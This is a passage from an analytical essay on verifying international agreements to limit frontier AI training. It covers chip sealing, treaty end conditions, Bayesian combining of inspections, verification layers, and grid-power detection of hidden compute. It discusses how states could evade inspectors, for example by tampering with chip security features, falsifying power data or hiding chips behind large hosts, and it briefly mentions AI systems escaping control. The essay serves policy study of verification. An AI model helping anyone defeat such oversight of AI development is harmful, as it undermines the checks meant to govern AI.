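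The floor also eases one of the hardest problems in verification, which is that nobody can prove a state has deleted every copy of a model. A hidden copy loses most of its value once a public model matches it. If the present gaps last, that would take about three to seven months for a model that was at the public frontier. Inspectors would do better to concentrate on new training, which could put the state ahead of anything it could download. But the floor makes a promise to end military AI harder to verify, because an army can adapt an open-weight model on its own computers, with no supplier to notice.

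### Slowing down a restart

Removing the chips is the most effective way to lengthen the reconstitution time. A state that sent its chips abroad would have to buy new ones, and a few governments could block the sale because so few companies make them. If the chips stayed in the country under seal, the delay would be much shorter. The 84,000 H100s in the example would fill 10,500 servers of eight, which crews could reinstall in about seven and a half weeks at 200 servers a day. A 90-day training run would bring the total to about five months. The main benefit of sealing would be warning, since inspectors would see the broken seals before the training started.

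Sealing AI chips has a drawback that South Africa did not face, because the chips soon become outdated. Chips locked up for five years would be obsolete. The state also could not run its finished models while the chips were sealed.

Letting the chips do monitored civilian work avoids that loss, much as South Africa used its HEU to make isotopes under IAEA inspection. But it adds almost nothing to reconstitution time, because operators could switch the chips to training within days. It would help only if monitors noticed the switch quickly, so it depends on sampling chip logs and removing the fast links between servers.

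A limit on new chips works more slowly. Inspectors could let a state replace only as many chips as they had watched it destroy, or none at all. Suppose a state with 84,000 H100s could buy no replacements and lost a fifth of its stock each year. After three years it would have about 43,000. But if the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the state would then need only about 3,100 chips to match a 2025 model in 90 days. If the compute needed fell only twofold a year, it would need 10,500. The state would fall further behind the frontier, but the limit would not stop it from regaining its former level.

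Skilled people are the hardest part of a capability to control, and the least intrusive measure is to give them good jobs doing permitted work. South Africa failed to do this, and some of its engineers ended up in the Khan network.

### When the limits should end

South Africa's promise has no end date, but governments may be unwilling to give up AI for ever, because they expect large benefits from it. The workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed on a cap on training compute like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, and considers when they should relax the agreement by raising the cap.

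None of the earlier treaties that Finke surveys, from naval limits in 1922 to the Paris climate agreement, was written to end once a particular goal was met. Most specify only how a dissatisfied member can leave. Finke judges possible conditions for ending a treaty by whether they correspond to the real danger, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether they have precedents.

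Conditions for lifting limits on AI can be easy to verify but poor measures of the danger. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but does not show whether AI has become safer, and developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the period preparing for a race. An absence of AI accidents is also easy to check, but weaker systems may be safe when stronger ones would not be, and someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause an accident deliberately. The only condition Finke rates highly for tracking the danger is progress in preparing for it, such as better ways to control AI systems or plans for mass unemployment, but experts disagree on how to measure that progress.

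Finke therefore recommends deferring the choice. The agreement would last five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions covering AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. This sensibly avoids arguing over definitions before signing, but it favours any government that wants to resume training, since that government only has to keep disagreeing.

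The organisation would also have to lower the cap during the five-year term if algorithms improved threefold a year, because that rate would use up the margin in MIRI's draft by the end of the term.

A member could also leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened it. Finke bases that period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, around four months, to give members time to respond if an outsider started building one. That estimate is reasonable for a newcomer, but a former leader that had kept its chips would have nothing to build and could finish a 90-day run before the notice period ended.

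## How several imperfect checks add up

A four-month notice period protects the other members only if they can tell when a state restarts work in secret. They would have to judge that from partial evidence, such as a chip count with gaps, some satellite images and a few interviews. Any one of these could miss a covert programme, but together they can support a much firmer judgement, provided they don't all fail for the same reason.

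### From suspicion to judgement

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much firmer. The calculation that put a value on the ANC's silence about hidden bombs also works for a set of inspections:

P = h × m / (h × m + 1 − h)

As before, h is the initial suspicion and P is the suspicion that remains after the checks find nothing. The new term, m, is the chance that all the checks would miss a programme that exists.

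In a hypothetical example, three checks would catch a covert programme 50, 60 and 40 percent of the time. If a miss by one check makes a miss by the others no more likely, all three would miss it 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 12 percent of the time. If the checks found nothing, a government that had put the chance of a covert programme at 10 percent would lower its estimate to 0.012 / 0.912, or about 1.3 percent. A government that had started at 50 percent would still put the chance at about 11 percent.

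But a single cause can defeat several checks. If every programme that escapes the best check also escapes the other two, the weaker checks add nothing, and m is 40 percent, the same as for the best check alone.

| Suspicion before the checks | After three clean checks that fail independently | After three clean checks that fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 11% | 29% |
| 80% | 32% | 62% |
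| 99% | 92% | 98% |

The last row describes a government that plans for the worst case. *Trust, but P(verify)*, by the nuclear specialists Panda and McKeon (2026), advises people working on AI verification to avoid worst-case thinking, but acknowledges that governments find this harder as the stakes rise. Lowering a suspicion of 99 percent to 1 percent would require checks that together miss only about one programme in 10,000, which no inspectorate could credibly promise.

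### False alarms and repeated visits

Checks also raise alarms about honest states, as the traces of HEU on the shrapnel near Potchefstroom did. Suppose each check in the example wrongly flags an honest state 10 percent of the time. At least one of the three will then do so 27 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^3). After an alarm, the probability of a covert programme is:

P = h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)a]

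where a is that 27 percent. With independent checks, a government that started at 10 percent would now be at about 27 percent, and one that started at 50 percent would be at 76. The same alarm would leave the first government thinking the state was probably honest and the second thinking it was probably cheating.

An alarm of this kind justifies asking questions but not punishment. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the specific point, then demand more intrusive checks there. Inspectors would call for a temporary shutdown of the chips or partial penalties only after those steps.

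Repeating a check helps if each visit has an independent chance of finding a covert programme. A yearly check that catches 40 percent of programmes would miss the same one five years in a row only 8 percent of the time (0.6^5). But repeated visits to a declared data centre may never reveal an undeclared one. If 30 percent of possible covert programmes were beyond the inspectors' reach, the chance of missing a programme (m) could never fall below 30 percent, and an initial suspicion of 10 percent could never fall below 3.2 percent. The IAEA's visits before September 1992 had this limit because none of them was to Circle.

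Repeating checks also produces more false alarms. If the chance of a false alarm is 10 percent a year, an honest state has a 65 percent chance of setting off at least one within ten years.

### The same rule for South Africa and Iraq

Foreign governments believed South Africa in 1993 but not Iraq in 2002, though neither was hiding the weapons they were worried about. Part of the reason was that governments were more suspicious of Iraq to begin with. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government gave a 10 percent chance to a hidden South African bomb and an 80 percent chance to hidden Iraqi weapons, because Saddam Hussein had lied to inspectors for years. If both countries had passed the same three independent checks, those estimates would have fallen to 1.3 percent for South Africa and 32 percent for Iraq.

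The evidence also differed, because inspectors could check South Africa's uranium against its production but had no comparable check for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. If the searches in Iraq would have missed a hidden stock half the time, the government would have ended up 67 percent confident that the weapons existed. That judgement would have been reasonable, though wrong, and would not have justified treating the weapons as a certainty.

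Iraq's missing records should have added little to the suspicion that it was hiding weapons. Evidence changes the probability of an explanation only if it is more likely under that explanation than under the alternative, and a state that destroys its weapons secretly and carelessly will also have gaps in its files. If 95 percent of states with hidden weapons would have such gaps, and 80 percent of states that had carelessly destroyed theirs, finding gaps would raise an 80 percent suspicion only to 83 percent. The U-235 missing from the Y-Plant's balance in 1992 was weak evidence for the same reason. The plant's managers had never measured their waste properly, so the books would probably have shown a discrepancy whether or not anyone had hidden HEU.

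### Six layers for AI

Baker and colleagues apply the idea of combined checks to AI. They describe six "layers", each of which, once fully developed, could in principle verify an agreement on large-scale AI by itself.

| Layer | What inspectors would rely on | What could defeat it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Chips that run only approved software and log their work | Tampering, or a chip maker that one side doesn't trust | Early versions exist, but attackers could probably break them |
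| Network taps | Devices, examined by both sides, that read the data passing between chips | Tampering, or forbidden work disguised as something else | Some versions could go onto existing chips; the strongest need new hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Readings that show how much computing took place, plus repeats of sampled work | False records built to pass the repeat test | Technical problems remain unsolved |
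| Whistleblowers | Staff who report violations | A small, loyal team | Nearly ready |
| Interviews | Staff who tell the truth or lie badly | Staff who lie well | Simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Good secrecy; other countries also can't easily check an agency's findings | In use for other purposes |

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent". That seems right when comparing chips with people, since a flaw in a power meter doesn't make an engineer less likely to talk. Layers within the same half of the table are more likely to fail together. Network taps and sensors both need a trusted computing centre to analyse what they collect, so a state that corrupted the centre could defeat both. A smuggled chip with no device attached would also escape both, and it might lack the security features that the first layer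 needs. The other three layers rely on whistleblowers, interviews and spies, and a project with 20 loyal people and many AI agents would be hard to detect through any of them.

A second problem is that the layers must cover every way of cheating. Inspectors must establish that the state has described its declared computing truthfully, that this computing follows the rules, that the declared data centres do no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. A state needs only one way to cheat, and it will choose the one inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations in each of the first three areas but only 30 percent of hidden data centres, their chance of catching a careful cheat is about 30 percent. Extra checks at declared sites would not improve it. Baker and colleagues note that this simplification ignores the possibility that a state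 commits small violations in several areas at once.

The layers based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. A state could probably get round the three based on chips until researchers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues list pilot projects and deliberate attempts to break the systems among the next steps. Scher and Thiergart likewise found that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of development, though they thought physical access could often substitute for missing technology.

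The position had not changed much by December 2026, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey by David (in Somerville) (2026), a LessWrong contributor who says he is not an expert. He expects that a treaty to pause training today would mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centres reopen. A state that renounces frontier AI now would therefore be most convincing if it left its chips idle, which would mean giving up their other uses too.

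The scheme would be much less useful for verifying a promise to end military AI. It covers work that uses thousands of chips for months, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small models may be enough for narrow military uses. Developing such models involves few people, and the computing could fall within the sensors' margin of error.

### Published estimates of detection

According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), IAEA standards aim for about a 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. The paper also applies the implied 10 percent miss rate to undeclared enrichment plants, which is generous to inspectors because they start with a list of declared material but have to find a secret plant. Scher considers covert AI work less detectable than past weapons programmes because only the chips and data centres leave a notable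 physical trace.

The most detailed figures for AI come from *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), which examines how American authorities could use electricity data to find a training run that a developer has spread over many small sites. Sixteen H100s with cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, roughly as much as 20 homes, so a site with its own meter would stand out. Utilities already find illegal cannabis farms and cryptocurrency mines this way. The developer could instead hide the chips behind the meter of a business that uses at least five times as much power. About 235,000 sites in the United States are large enough, and inspectors would have to visit a random selection of them.

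If inspectors visit a fraction f of those sites, and n of the sites hold hidden chips, the chance of missing all n is about (1 − f)^n. The table gives the number of inspections needed each year for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site with hidden chips within two years.

| Size of training run (operations) | Hidden sites with 16 H100s each | Inspections a year | Inspections a year if small sites can also hide in much larger hosts |
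|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

With 2,649 inspections a year, spread evenly, inspectors would have about a 53 percent chance of finding a training run of 10^26 operations within six months and about a 78 percent chance within a year. Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

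Splitting up the chips also makes it more likely that someone will report the project, because someone at each host would probably know about the equipment. If one person at each of the 131 sites had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report over two years would be 93 percent. The two checks together do better than independent ones would, because splitting up the chips to hide them from satellites creates more witnesses.

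Parshall assumes that every visit to a hidden site finds the chips. If inspectors overlooked them half the time, they would need about twice as many visits. The method also requires accurate electricity data. That is a reasonable assumption for a government policing its own companies, but a government running the covert programme itself could falsify the data or build a private power supply. The calculation doesn't account for this. Foreign inspectors would need their own meters.

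Estimates for state programmes are rougher. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out with full confidence, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to an owner, and expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough and very loose upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, since a state could match the largest training runs of 2025 with less than a tenth as many chips.

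The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, has estimated how many chips China could divert without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, if it started a year before an agreement between the two countries. A supplement to *Plan A*, the group's proposal for such an agreement, gives a range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The middle estimate is as high as 1.5 million H100-equivalents because the scenario assumes a far larger world stock than today's. The same percentages of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be 20,000 to 280,000. Matching that year's largest training runs in 90 days takes 84,000. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

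Rodriguez and Cox report an argument from a podcast interview about the plan that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones, because about 99 percent of AI computing takes place in large data centres that governments could declare. This is reassuring if others continue development under inspection, but less so if everyone has stopped, because a small secret project could then take the lead.

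Estimates of chip smuggling show how investigators can combine partial evidence. Epoch AI runs simulations based on indictments and investigative reporting to estimate how much computing power smugglers have brought into China. It looks at both how chips leave lawful supply chains and how dealers resell them in China. Investigators can check one kind of evidence against the other because every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages. The two kinds are not fully independent, since some sources describe both stages.

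### How much doubt a government will accept

These figures can't determine how much doubt a government should accept. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each government's number reflected how much doubt it would tolerate, not a technical calculation. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

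Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, expects the same dispute over AI and thinks better monitoring could make it worse. More powerful monitoring also reveals more of a laboratory's secrets, so the inspected state may restrict what it hands over. That leaves more doubt, which opponents of the agreement can use to demand still more access. A government that adds a seventh layer could therefore lose some of the cooperation that the other six depend on.

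As in the prisoner's dilemma, inspections have to be better when cheating pays more. Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of inspections that also takes the penalty into account. A rational state cheats only if:

chance of being caught < gain / (gain + penalty)

If a state would gain as much from cheating as it would lose from the penalty, a 50 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter it. If the gain is 19 times the penalty, the chance must be 95 percent. Governments can therefore make up for weak inspections by agreeing on harsher penalties, but only if inspectors find the violation in time. Daley points out that if inspectors find a forbidden training run only after the state has finished and copied the model, they learn of the violation but get no warning in time to stop it.
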